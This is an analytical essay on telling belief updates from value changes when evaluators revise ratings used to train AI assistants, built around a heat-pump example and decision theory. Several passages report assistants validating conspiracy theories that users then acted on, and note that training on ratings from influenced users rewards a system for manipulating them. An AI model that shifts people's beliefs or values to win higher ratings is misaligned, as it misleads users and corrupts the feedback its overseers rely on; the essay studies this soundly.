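# Telling belief updates apart from value change when evaluators revise their ratings

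## Two ratings of the same thing, and what may have changed between them

Developers of AI assistants ask people, called evaluators, to rate what the assistants produce, and they train later versions on the ratings. Evaluators sometimes rate the same answer differently after talking further with the assistant or seeing what came of its advice. Someone then has to decide how to interpret the new rating and whether to use it. The evaluator may have learned something about the answer, or she may have come to care about different things. Decision theory has long distinguished these as changes in belief and changes in preference. AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people want, faces the problem of telling them apart because so much of its data consists of ratings.

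Take an evaluator who asks an assistant how to heat her house. The assistant recommends a particular heat pump, and she rates the recommendation on a ten-point scale. Two features matter to her, saving money and quiet running. She gives each a weight of 5, a weight being the number that says how much a feature counts in her rating. She thinks the pump will save money with probability 0.8 and run quietly with probability 0.2. Multiply each weight by its probability, add the results, and her rating comes out:

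5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 4 + 1 = 5

She then talks with the assistant about the pump for a while and rates the recommendation again. This time she says 6.5.

In general, her rating is the sum of w × p over the features she cares about, where w is a feature's weight and p is the probability she gives to the pump having it. A pump she was sure would do both things would get 10, and one she was sure would do neither would get 0. Nobody does this sum in her head, and the formula is crude. For example, it makes quiet running worth the same 5 points whether or not the pump saves any money. But it separates what she believes from what she cares about, which is the main thing needed here. A belief update is a change in the probabilities, which represent what she takes to be true about the pump or about what will follow from buying it. A value change is a change in the weights while her beliefs about the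 facts stay fixed.

*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cognitive states, which describe what the world is like, from conative states, which aim to bring something about in it. The probabilities belong with the cognitive states and the weights with the conative ones. The distinction is less clear than it seems, though, because the paper's list of conative states that drive behaviour includes beliefs about consequences.

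*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a concrete example of this split. Someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A conversation with an AI assistant might convince her that the land is degraded scrubland, when in fact endangered species live there. Or it might leave her factual beliefs unchanged but pressure her, without her noticing, into thinking that economic needs should override protecting the environment. Either change could lead her to support the development, so asking only whether she supports it would not show which one had occurred.

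### What can move a rating

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people use a browser extension for two weeks. The extension prompted them to rate a chatbot conversation on a five-point scale soon after having it, and again when they opened an email that seemed related to the same topic. The participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 cases, falling in 32. Their relevance ratings changed in 54 cases, falling in 36 and rising in 18.

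This study is weak evidence about how often people revise their ratings, or in which direction. It had only eight participants, about 69% of the conversations captured by the extension concerned homework, and trust was the only one of five dimensions where the shift was statistically significant (p = 0.045). The interviews are more useful because participants explained their judgments. One had relied on ChatGPT when telling colleagues about a workplace policy. A colleague replied that the policy was no longer in force, and she lowered her rating after confirming this elsewhere. Another tried a chatbot's recipe and found the instructions confusing and the meal smaller than she expected. She had not rated that conversation through the extension, but her experience shows how following a chatbot's advice can change a first impression. A third participant discussed a school project with a chatbot,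 read several papers, and then raised his scores for relevance and accuracy.

These are mostly belief updates. The evaluator learned something new about the answer after first rating it. In the heat pump case, she might have learned during the conversation that the pump has a low-noise mode, and so raised her probability that it would run quietly.

Changes of weight are harder to find in the interviews. One participant said that the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot affirmed her, and she became more critical of supportive answers. She may have learned that praise from a chatbot carries little information, which would be a belief update, or she may have come to care less about warmth, which would be a change of weight. Her account fits both. In the heat pump example, the conversation could easily dwell on energy bills until noise seemed minor. Because the evaluator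 is surer of the savings than of the quiet, shifting weight from quiet to savings will raise her rating, even if she learns nothing new about the pump.

The thing she rated may have changed, even if her beliefs and weights did not. If the assistant qualified its advice halfway through the conversation, say by suggesting a different place to mount the unit, the 5 and the 6.5 are ratings of two different recommendations. She may also have interpreted the same text differently the second time. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment in which the pattern of belief change looked noticeably different when the researchers classified answers by the stance participants thought the AI had taken rather than the stance it actually took. Memory can also affect a second rating. Participants in the browser study sometimes had to piece together what they had asked and which parts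 of the answer they had used before they could judge it again.

A rating can also change because the evaluator uses the scale differently. An evaluator who has since seen several worse recommendations may feel that 5 was too low for this one, even though her beliefs about the pump are the same. People also report in coarse steps. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) is a reanalysis of 7,200 trials in which 240 participants repeatedly reported their beliefs while working with an AI system, and in many of those trials the report did not visibly move. The beliefs may really have stayed the same, but participants could equally have rounded their answers, used the slider coarsely, or not bothered to report changes below some threshold. The data concern reported beliefs, not ratings of outputs, but there is no obvious reason why ratings would not have the same problem. If small changes can go unreported,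 a later jump may combine several of them, so the last thing that happened before the jump did not necessarily cause it.

Some of the difference may also be noise. A person who answers the same question on two afternoons will often give slightly different ratings for no identifiable reason. A change of a point and a half on a ten-point scale is probably more than noise, but nobody can be sure without knowing how much her ratings vary when nothing has happened.

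### How a rating becomes a training signal

These ratings matter outside psychology because developers use them to train AI assistants. Sharma and colleagues outline the usual process. Developers first train a large language model on a great deal of text. They then collect human judgements of the model's outputs and train a second model, the preference model, to imitate those judgements. During fine-tuning, the later stage that turns the language model into an assistant, the preference model scores new outputs, and training uses these scores as the reward to increase. Developers now also use synthetic data generated from written specifications of how the assistant should behave, but human feedback is still central.

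The preference model is trained only on the evaluator's rating, such as a 5 or a 6.5, and not on the two weights and two probabilities behind it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that methods for learning what people want generally assume that people have full information when they give feedback. These methods therefore treat the effects of beliefs, moods and biases as preferences. In one of their examples, a method that assumes a weak chess player knows what she is doing may infer that she is trying to lose.

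The same mistake can easily arise with the heat pump. Suppose the pump is certain to be quiet, and a learning method is given this fact and assumes the evaluator knows it too. Savings account for 4 of her 5 points, which leaves 1 point for quiet running, so the method infers a weight of 1 on that feature. Her actual weight is 5. She cares a good deal about noise but doubted that the pump would be quiet.

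Carroll and colleagues think it odd to say that someone wants something different when only her beliefs about the world have changed. They are inclined to say the same about passing states, such as not wanting breakfast because one has just eaten it. They also think it would be very hard to separate all these factors from preference, and that developers may have to accept reward functions that mix them.

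There is a decent case for the developer using the later rating. The participant who learned that the workplace policy had lapsed could judge ChatGPT's answer better than when she first read it. *RLHS* (2025) builds on this idea with hindsight ratings, which evaluators give after seeing real or simulated outcomes. In its marketplace study, participants rated their satisfaction after deciding whether to buy, and again after learning how things had turned out. But the heat pump evaluator's 6.5 is not a hindsight rating, because no one has installed a pump. The only thing that happened between her two ratings was a conversation with the system whose advice she is rating.

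That makes it hard to dismiss the other possibility, that the second rating is higher because the system influenced her. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* found that participants switched sides to match an opposing AI in 21.0% of cases and did not change their belief at all in 22.1%. The percentages alone do not show how many of those who switched were right to. But a developer who trains on ratings from people the system has already influenced is, in effect, rewarding it for influencing them.

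Approval from users is a poor safeguard against misleading them. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had marked with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. They used a classifier to flag conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and the flagged conversations drew thumbs-up at rates above the baseline. So did conversations where users appeared to have taken on false beliefs. Where there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had already gone wrong, the rate was well below the baseline, which the researchers attributed to the regret that users often expressed in those conversations. People seem to mark the assistant down for harm they have noticed, and it is hard to notice that one's own belief is false. The study shows that users can give a high rating after being misled,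 but not that misleading them causes higher ratings, because it is observational, the classifier makes mistakes, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

### What changed, and was the change acceptable?

Belief updates are not always learning, and value changes are not always the result of tampering, so knowing which one occurred does not settle whether the revised rating is acceptable.

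Sharma and colleagues describe a group of about 50 cases in which users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and other distorted stories that the assistant had validated. Some acted on these beliefs by cancelling subscriptions, sending confrontational messages or ending relationships. Most expressed continued belief and no regret. These were bad belief updates, because what the users took to be true became less accurate. If one of them had re-rated the assistant's first reply, the rating would quite likely have risen.

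A value change can also be good. Franklin and colleagues note that people can have sexist or racist instincts which they wish they did not have. Suppose an evaluator marks advice down slightly whenever it appears under a woman's name. She knows that the name is no evidence of the advice's quality, and she dislikes this habit in herself. Over some months the habit fades. She has learned no new fact about any of the advice, and only the weight she puts on the name has changed. Her later ratings are better than her earlier ones, and she would readily agree that they are.

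The pattern of ratings also cannot settle whether a change was acceptable. Carroll and colleagues show this with two invented cases. In the first, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by exposing him to conspiracy theories. Beforehand, he values being left alone at 10 and being influenced at −100; afterwards, he values being left alone at −100 and being influenced at 100. In the second, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She does not want the nudge, but once energised she is glad of it, and wants such nudges even for times when she will be tired again. The formal description of Diana's case, including her ratings, is identical to Bob's. Most people will nonetheless want the system to leave Bob alone, and many will be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana, though some will find that paternalistic. The difference between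 the cases lies in what happened to each person, which the ratings do not record.

Someone who has to decide about the heat pump rating therefore needs to know what changed before asking whether the change was a good one, because how to judge the change depends on what changed. If the evaluator now expects a quieter pump, the manufacturer's noise figures will help show whether she is right. If noise has stopped bothering her, there is nothing to look up, and the person deciding has to find out how that happened and whether she stands by it.

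## Why a before-and-after comparison does not show which changed

Suppose the only record is the pair of numbers, 5 before the conversation and 6.5 after it. Perhaps the assistant mentioned a low-noise mode, and the evaluator raised her probability that the pump would run quietly from 0.2 to 0.5. Her weights stayed at 5 and 5, so her new rating is:

5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.5 = 4 + 2.5 = 6.5

Or perhaps she learned nothing about the pump. The conversation kept coming back to her heating bills, and by the end she gave savings a weight of 7.5 and quiet running a weight of 2.5. Her probabilities are still 0.8 and 0.2:

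7.5 × 0.8 + 2.5 × 0.2 = 6 + 0.5 = 6.5

The belief update in the low-noise story and the value change in the heating-bills story lead to exactly the same rating. A mixture of the two can also produce it. For example, she would still say 6.5 if her weights moved to 6 and 4 and her probability of quiet rose to 0.425. Her rating is only one number, so it can't determine two weights and two probabilities.

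More detailed ratings only partly help. Suppose she also says how many points each feature contributed. That separates the two stories, because savings and quiet contribute 4 and 2.5 points in the low-noise story and 6 and 0.5 in the heating-bills story. But it does not show which weight and probability produced each contribution, because many pairs of numbers have the same product. Contributions of 4 and 2.5 fit weights of 5 and 5 with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, but they also fit weights of 6 and 4 with probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.625.

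### Choices fix only the products

Decision theorists faced this problem long before anyone trained AI systems on ratings. In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, a person chooses between acts, and each act has a consequence in each possible state of the world. An act's expected utility is the average utility of its consequences, weighted by the probability of each state. The person prefers acts with higher expected utility. The theorist sees only these preferences and tries to infer the probabilities and utilities from them.

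Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, shows why this fails without a further assumption. Let μ(s) be the person's probability for state s, and let u(s) be her utility for some consequence in that state. Choose any other probabilities μ′(s), as long as none is zero, and rescale the utilities to match:

u′(s) = u(s) × μ(s) / μ′(s)

Then μ′(s) × u′(s) = μ(s) × u(s) in every state. If a state's probability is halved, the utility of every outcome in it is doubled. Every act keeps the same expected utility, so every choice stays the same. No one could tell which set of probabilities is the person's own, even from a complete record of every choice she would make.

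Savage dealt with this by assuming that a consequence has the same utility for a person in every state. This rules out the rescaling, which multiplies utilities by different factors in different states, and leaves only one set of probabilities.

The assumption is often false. Tsakas adapts an example from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. A man is paralysed by a neurological illness, and his wife does not know whether he will recover within the year. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, her indifference means she gives him a 90% chance of recovery, because she would lose $10,000 if he recovers and gain $90,000 if he does not. But she loves her husband, and money is worth more to her if he is well enough to enjoy it with her. If it is worth 81 times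 as much when he recovers, the same indifference means she gives him only a 10% chance. Savage conceded to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

A higher rating for a heat pump can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the evaluator might lose her job next winter, and lower bills would matter far more to her if she did. If she rates the pump higher after a conversation about bills, she may now think she is more likely to lose her job, or she may now think being short of money would be worse than she had supposed. Assuming that savings are worth the same to her with or without a job would remove the ambiguity, but that assumption is plainly untrue.

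Consistent choices do not separate beliefs from values either. If someone's choices show that she ranks consequences the same way in every state, a theorist can usually describe them with a utility that ignores the state. Tsakas points out that such a description can exist without being the true one. How much this matters depends on the purpose. All the descriptions make the same predictions about which insurance the wife will buy, so an insurer need not choose between them, but someone who wants to know whether she will book a holiday for next summer must. A developer who only wants to predict ratings of similar answers is in much the same position as the insurer, but one who wants to know whether a changed rating reflects learning has to choose between the descriptions.

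Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory without Savage's division into states, acts and consequences. In their theory, a person assigns each proposition, such as "the pump runs quietly", a probability and a desirability. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. This avoids Savage's assumption, but different sets of probabilities and desirabilities can still fit the same ranking of propositions. To construct another set, we can set the scale so that the overall average desirability is 0, choose a number c, multiply each proposition's probability by (1 + c × its desirability), and divide its desirability by the same amount. The ranking stays the same as long as c is small enough to keep every probability positive.

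For example, suppose the evaluator thinks quiet and noisy running are equally likely, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. Setting c to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25 and the desirabilities to about 0.67 and −2. She now expects quiet but dreads noise, yet her preferences are the same as before, and so is the product of probability and desirability for each proposition. The freedom to choose c disappears if there is no limit to how good or bad things can be for her, but that is a strong assumption to make just to interpret a heat pump rating.

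### What a further assumption can buy

Tsakas's own solution replaces Savage's assumption with one that is easier to defend. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial, and his wife knows he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which one he got, so her bets about it reveal her beliefs in the ordinary way. Say she thinks there is an 80% chance that he got the drug if he recovers, and a 40% chance if he does not. Her overall probability that he got it must come to 50%, which is possible only if she gives him a 25% chance of recovering:

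0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5

So the probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing by the 0.5 probability of a placebo gives a 0.1 probability that he recovers if he gets the placebo. Tsakas assumes that a placebo would not change her view of his chances, so before the trial she believed he had a 10% chance of recovering.

This works only if the wife is indifferent between drug and placebo once she knows how her husband is. She must also accept the 50% figure and believe that a placebo makes no difference. Her choices can sometimes disprove these assumptions but can never prove them. Tsakas compares the method to instrumental variables in econometrics, where researchers also replace an implausible assumption with one they can defend on other grounds. Someone interpreting a changed rating has to make a similar substitution, using extra judgements that can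 distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in values.

### When the person may not be rational

Savage and Jeffrey both assume that the person's choices serve her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what can be inferred without that assumption. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her rationality, biases and false beliefs. An observer who knows what she would do in every situation still has to work out which reward function and planner produced the behaviour.

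Their first result is almost trivial to prove. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour, so every reward function is compatible with everything the person does. They cite an earlier result which implies that, whatever a system does when it can't tell which reward function is correct, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

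Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations, as scientists often do with this sort of problem, does not help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the planner and reward function together. One explanation is that the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she is doing. Both are about as simple as any explanation can be, because any account that reproduces her behaviour has to contain the information needed to generate it, and these contain very little else.

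The same behaviour can also be explained by reversing everything the person wants and having her planner work against those wants. This explanation is hardly any longer than the original. An evaluator who wanted noisy, expensive heating and always rated against her own wishes would give the same 5 and 6.5.

These results are proven, given a reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would consider sensible is more complicated than the degenerate ones. They argue that human biases are numerous and irregular, that people and cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and that nobody has found a simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour. These are decent reasons, but even someone who rejects them still faces the upside-down explanation, which is always about as simple as the sensible one.

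People can still understand each other, and nobody believes that the evaluator secretly wants noise. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because observation alone cannot supply them.

A poker example in their appendix comes closer to the problem with ratings. Alice holds a strong hand that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, going by the odds, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and think from his confident play that his hand is stronger. The call makes sense either way, because both her aims and her beliefs about who will win are exact opposites in the two cases.

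An observer could look at how Alice reaches her decision, such as whether she calculates from the cards or watches Bob. He could also watch her play other hands, including ones where she knows what Bob holds. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would usually work between humans, but only because the observer already assumes a great deal about what people are like. Asking Alice has the same problem, because her answer is also behavior, and using it means assuming that she knows her own reasons and reports them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values can shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

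For the heat pump, fairly modest assumptions are enough to leave only one answer. If the evaluator's weights and her probability of savings stayed the same, her probability of quiet must now be 0.5 to give a rating of 6.5. If both probabilities stayed the same and the weights still add up to 10, the weights must now be 7.5 and 2.5. It may be reasonable to assume that weights rarely change much in half an hour, but that assumption is weakest in the case that matters most here, where a persuasive assistant may have changed them.

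Armstrong and Mindermann also discuss the case in which an AI system changes how a person behaves. She may be rational throughout and now want something different, or the system may have pushed her into behaviour that no longer serves what she has always wanted. Both explanations fit her behaviour before and after. A developer who accepts the first will treat her later rating as the right guide to what she wants, while one who accepts the second will go back to the earlier rating.

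### Is wanting quiet a value at all?

So far the weights have stood for what the evaluator cares about, but she probably wants a quiet pump for a reason. A preference is instrumental if a person holds it because of what she believes its object will bring about, and fundamental if it does not rest on such a belief. If she wants quiet only so that she can sleep, her weight on quiet depends partly on her belief that quiet will help her sleep.

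Suppose she gives sleeping well a weight of 10 and thinks there is a 0.5 chance that a noisy pump would keep her awake. Quiet then has a weight of 10 × 0.5 = 5. Suppose she also gives keeping up her mortgage payments a weight of 10 and thinks there is a 0.5 chance that lower bills would determine whether she can. Savings then have a weight of 5 as well.

During the conversation she comes to think that she would soon get used to a hum, and her estimate of the chance that noise would keep her awake falls to 0.25. She also realises that her employer is likely to cut her hours, and her estimate of the chance that lower bills would make the difference rises to 0.75. Her weights are now 2.5 for quiet and 7.5 for savings, exactly as in the heating-bills story. Her values changed if we describe them in terms of the pump's features, but if we describe them in terms of sleep and the mortgage, she only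 updated two beliefs.

So even a full list of her weights and probabilities would not tell us whether her beliefs or her values changed unless we also chose the level at which to define her values. She may also want quiet partly for sleep and partly for its own sake, and then we would have to split the change in weight between those two reasons.

### How far down do beliefs go?

In their 1977 essay *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took this reasoning about as far as it can go. They proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and look for changes in prices and incomes, including subtle ones, when behaviour changes. For example, a person who listens to a lot of classical music gets better at enjoying it, so each hour gives her more enjoyment than it used to. She listens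 more, but her underlying taste for that enjoyment hasn't changed.

Mises Daily's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, a critical essay named after Stigler and Becker's paper, makes the obvious objection. Someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year would normally say that her tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker argue that saying so tends to end the search for an explanation. They defended their approach as more productive, and by that standard, the way people talk about their tastes is only weak evidence against it. But the approach could be useful to economists without accurately describing an evaluator's mind.

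Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014), in another work titled *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, tested the idea in a field experiment. They randomly changed the opportunities open to some participants and tracked their confidence and their attitudes to risk and competition. Attitudes to risk and competition behaved over time as Stigler and Becker's framework would allow, while confidence seemed to depend on past experiences. This result is mixed, and confidence is an imperfect test of whether tastes change because it is partly a belief about one's own abilities. No experiment of this kind can rule out fixed tastes at some deeper level.

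*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2009) sets out three models that differ in what they allow to change. In the first, classical conditioning, the only change comes from new information. The person becomes certain of something and adjusts her other beliefs according to what she already thought would follow from it. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* adds that these conditional beliefs must stay the same.

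Suppose the evaluator starts with a probability of 0.2 that the pump has a low-noise mode. She thinks the pump would run quietly with probability 0.8 if it has the mode and 0.05 if it does not. Her probability that it runs quietly is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. If she becomes certain that the pump has the mode, this probability rises to 0.8, and with weights of 5 and 5 she rates the recommendation 8.

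Her actual rating was 6.5. Bradley's second model, named after Jeffrey, also allows her prior beliefs to change. She might only half trust what the assistant tells her about the mode, and raise its probability to 0.6 without becoming certain. Then her probability of quiet is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5, and her rating is 6.5. What she cares about hasn't changed, but she may not be able to name a definite fact that she learned. This makes the update harder to check, because the assistant's confident tone could have changed her beliefs as easily as its evidence.

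Bradley's third model, generalised conditioning, also lets her fundamental desires change. It can describe everything the other two can, so even if it fits her ratings well, that is no evidence that her desires changed. *The kinematics of belief and desire* treats preference change as a matter of judgement and of making up one's mind, rather than something that follows mechanically from fixed desires and new information. On that view, the evaluator may have had no settled opinion about noise when she first said 5, and may have formed one during the conversation. Calling this a change in the weight she gives noise would then be a little misleading.

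### When different reasons start to count

Some changes are hard to describe as learning. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, describe a businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. He may have learned something from the crash, but new information seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) propose that a person's preferences depend only on the properties of the options that motivate her at the time. They illustrate this with cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. Someone motivated by both properties ranks a healthy cake that is not sweet above a sweet one that is unhealthy. If only sweetness motivates her, she reverses that ranking. Both rankings follow from one underlying ordering of properties, which they call the weighing relation: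 sweet and healthy together come first, then healthy alone, then sweet alone, then neither. This ordering stays fixed even when different properties motivate her.

Under certain conditions, the account reduces to adding up the values of whichever properties currently motivate the person. This gives another explanation of the heat pump rating. Suppose the evaluator always knew that the pump would cut her carbon emissions, but never thought about it when rating heating advice. The conversation brings it to mind, and it is worth 1.5 points to her. Her rating goes from 5 to 6.5, although she has learned nothing and her weights on savings and quiet are the same. (The formula would now allow scores above 10, so a more careful version would rescale it.) Her weight on emissions in the rating has gone from 0 to 1.5, which counts as a value change even though the weighing relation is the same.

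Dietrich and List also think that some of these changes, but not all, can be explained as learning new information about more finely described options. A person who only learns should not keep switching back and forth between two preferences, since learning rules possibilities out and does not normally bring them back. She also should not need to protect herself against her own future choices, but a man fighting alcoholism may stay out of a bar because he expects the appeal of wine to change what he wants once he is inside. Explaining every change as new information would also require people to hold beliefs and preferences about an enormous number of finely described outcomes, including some they have never thought of.

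Dietrich and List find another way of keeping preferences fixed more promising, which is to say that the person's preferences over options as she perceives them are stable and only her perception has changed. The evaluator used to see a cheap, noisy machine and now sees a cheap, noisy, low-carbon one. They think the choice between this description and the original one is partly a matter of taste, and that psychological research may be needed to decide. They also accept that their model needs further assumptions, such as which situations bring which properties to mind, before it makes definite predictions.

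### Choosing a level for a practical purpose

The right level can depend on what the developer deciding about the 6.5 would do with the answer. The developer doesn't need to know which level is ultimately correct. Some philosophers hold that values are themselves beliefs about what is good, and the developer has to decide before that debate is settled. A changed belief can be checked against the facts, so it makes sense to keep asking what the evaluator wants a feature for as long as each answer contains a claim that someone could check without relying on her or the assistant. Whatever is left when the answers no longer contain such claims can count as her values for this purpose.

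In the heat pump case, this means going down at least one level. "I would soon get used to a hum" is a claim about her sleep, and a few nights near a running unit would test it. If she is wrong, the 6.5 rests partly on a false belief, and the developer has a good reason not to reward the advice that produced it. Someone who considered only the pump's features would have recorded a change in how much she cares about noise, without checking whether she would get used to it. But if she says she has simply decided a silent house is not worth paying for, that can count as a change in her values.

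Going deeper also has a drawback. Stigler and Becker assumed that tastes are fixed, so at their level of analysis every changed rating has to come from something else. Concluding that her values did not change would then tell us nothing, because no rating could have led to a different conclusion.

Other purposes call for other levels. A company that wants to know whether its assistant is making users care less about noise or the environment may reasonably stay with the features, because it wants to detect the shift whatever caused it. In Sharma and colleagues' case of a person deciding whether to support clearing a forest, the classification can depend on the level. If she comes to put economic needs above the environment, her values have changed at the level of those two concerns. If she did so because the assistant convinced her that the development would bring hundreds of jobs to a poor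 town, the same shift is a belief update one level down, and someone can check the number of jobs.

Whatever the level, the person deciding should choose it before seeing the second rating and use it for both. Otherwise a developer can keep looking until he finds a belief that changed if he likes the 6.5, or stop at the first weight that changed if he doesn't.

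## Collecting judgements that separate beliefs from values

Two ratings aren't enough to show whether the heat pump evaluator learned something or came to care about different things. The developer has to ask her more questions, most of them both before and after the conversation. It makes sense to first rule out explanations that involve neither her beliefs nor her values.

### Rating the same thing again, blind

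The developer should save the exact text of the recommendation and have the evaluator rate that text both times. Otherwise she may rate the original advice first and a qualified version of it later. The second rating should also be blind, with the text shown among several others and without the assistant's name or her earlier score, because she may rate the assistant's work more highly after a friendly half-hour with it. She may still recognise the advice, so blinding works better after a few days than after a few minutes.

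Judgements can change a lot even when the things judged stay the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models whose names are hidden until after the vote, and votes that one is better, that they tie, or that both are bad. The researchers used 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of unchanged models. They counted a model as unchanged if its developer sold it as a dated, fixed version or had published it for anyone to download.

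For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Meanwhile, the models on the site got much better. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" across all votes only went from 19.4% at the start to 20.6% at the end.

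Individual voters became harsher over time, so turnover alone does not explain the rise in "both are bad" votes. Among 24,508 voters seen over at least a month, the same voter's share of these votes rose by 1.90 points a month. The rise was 2.30 points a month when the researchers compared the same voter on the same pair, although this estimate uses only 11,642 votes. Each "voter" is a network address, so an office may count as one person. Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each additional month.

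People did not change their minds about which model was better. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over seven and a half months. That share plausibly changed by at most 1.9 percentage points in either direction, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 percentage points. The stronger model's share did fall in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes.

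The main weakness in this evidence is that changes in the prompts could explain the rise. The models were fixed, but the questions people typed were not, and the records contain no prompt text. Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of each prompt, and the rise barely changed. On easy English prompts it was still 1.30 points a month. To explain the rise, unrecorded features of the prompts would have to matter between 2.7 and 36 times as much as the recorded ones, depending on how much of the variation in votes one thinks prompts could account for. The rise also remained after adjustments for changes to the website and for signs that a company was running a fixed model differently, so the voters probably changed.

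What changed in the voters is much less clear. In the researchers' model, a voter says both answers are bad when even the one she perceives as better falls below her threshold for an acceptable answer. She can therefore become harsher because her threshold rises or because she reads more closely and notices flaws she used to miss. The researchers call both changes becoming pickier, and they cannot tell the two apart from their data.

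Anyone interpreting a changed rating most needs to know whether the voter learned something new about the answer. If she now spots a false statement in it, she has updated her beliefs. If she always saw the statement but no longer tolerates it, she may care more about accuracy, or she may just use the word "bad" more freely. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to tell closer reading from a higher threshold. An evaluator could list the flaws she sees each time, and if she lists the same ones but scores the answer lower, closer reading is an unlikely explanation.

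The study also corrects for drift. For each of 18 models with enough votes, the researchers estimated how harsh voters were each month using only pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted this estimate from the votes on the model's own pairs. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse. The correction reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month, and only three models still had a significant rise.

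A developer can do something similar with the heat pump evaluator by having her rate a few saved answers on other subjects, such as a recipe and a travel plan, before and after the conversation. If those ratings rise by half a point on average, she is probably using the scale more generously, and her 6.5 is closer to a 6 on her original scale. The reference answers should not be about heating, because a change in how much she cares about noise would also move her ratings of other heat pumps, and subtracting that movement would hide the change the developer is looking for. Even with unrelated answers, the correction can remove real learning if she has become better at spotting mistakes in general.

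The developer can also compare her ratings of other heating advice before and after the conversation. Suppose she thinks a second pump will save money with probability 0.2 and run quietly with probability 0.8. With weights of 5 for savings and 5 for quiet, she rates it 5. If the conversation only taught her about the first pump's low-noise mode, her rating of the second pump stays at 5. If it changed her weights to 7.5 for savings and 2.5 for quiet, that rating falls to 3.5. This comparison only works if her beliefs about the second pump stayed the same, so the developer has to ask her about them.

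### Asking about beliefs separately

Belief questions should leave out how good the recommendation is. The developer might ask her how likely she would be to hear the pump from her bed at night, and how likely her heating bill would be to fall by a tenth. Someone could check both claims. If her probability of quiet goes from 0.2 to 0.5, that supports the low-noise story. If neither probability changes, the heating-bills story looks more likely.

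People's reports of their beliefs often don't change, though, and the results in *The Belief Update Gate* are a reason not to rely on those reports too heavily. Participants in that experiment saw an AI system's answer to a grammar, travel or image question, decided whether to use it, and found out whether it was correct. They then estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely the system was to be right in future. The estimate did not change in 67.3% of trials, and it changed by less than five points in 76.4%.

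The researchers compared these changes with those of an ideal Bayesian, who revises probabilities exactly as the evidence requires. Overall, the slope relating actual to ideal changes was 0.494, so reports moved about half as much as they should have. Among the reports that moved, the slope was 0.949. This doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly once they respond, because selecting the reports that moved leaves out the weakest responses. The researchers treat the higher figure as a description of the data, not as evidence of how people learn.

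The people who never changed their estimates had about as much to learn as everyone else. The feedback they received differed from their existing beliefs by 0.443 on average, compared with 0.446 for the others. By the end of a task, their estimates differed from the system's actual accuracy by 0.295 on average, compared with 0.211 for the others.

Identifying value changes by elimination can fail when evaluators repeat an old probability even though their belief has changed. Suppose the evaluator's probability of quiet rises from 0.2 to 0.3, but she reports 0.2 again because the difference seems too small to bother with. With a weight of 5, the unreported change adds half a point to her rating. The developer sees a higher rating with no change in reported belief, and wrongly attributes the half point to a change in her values.

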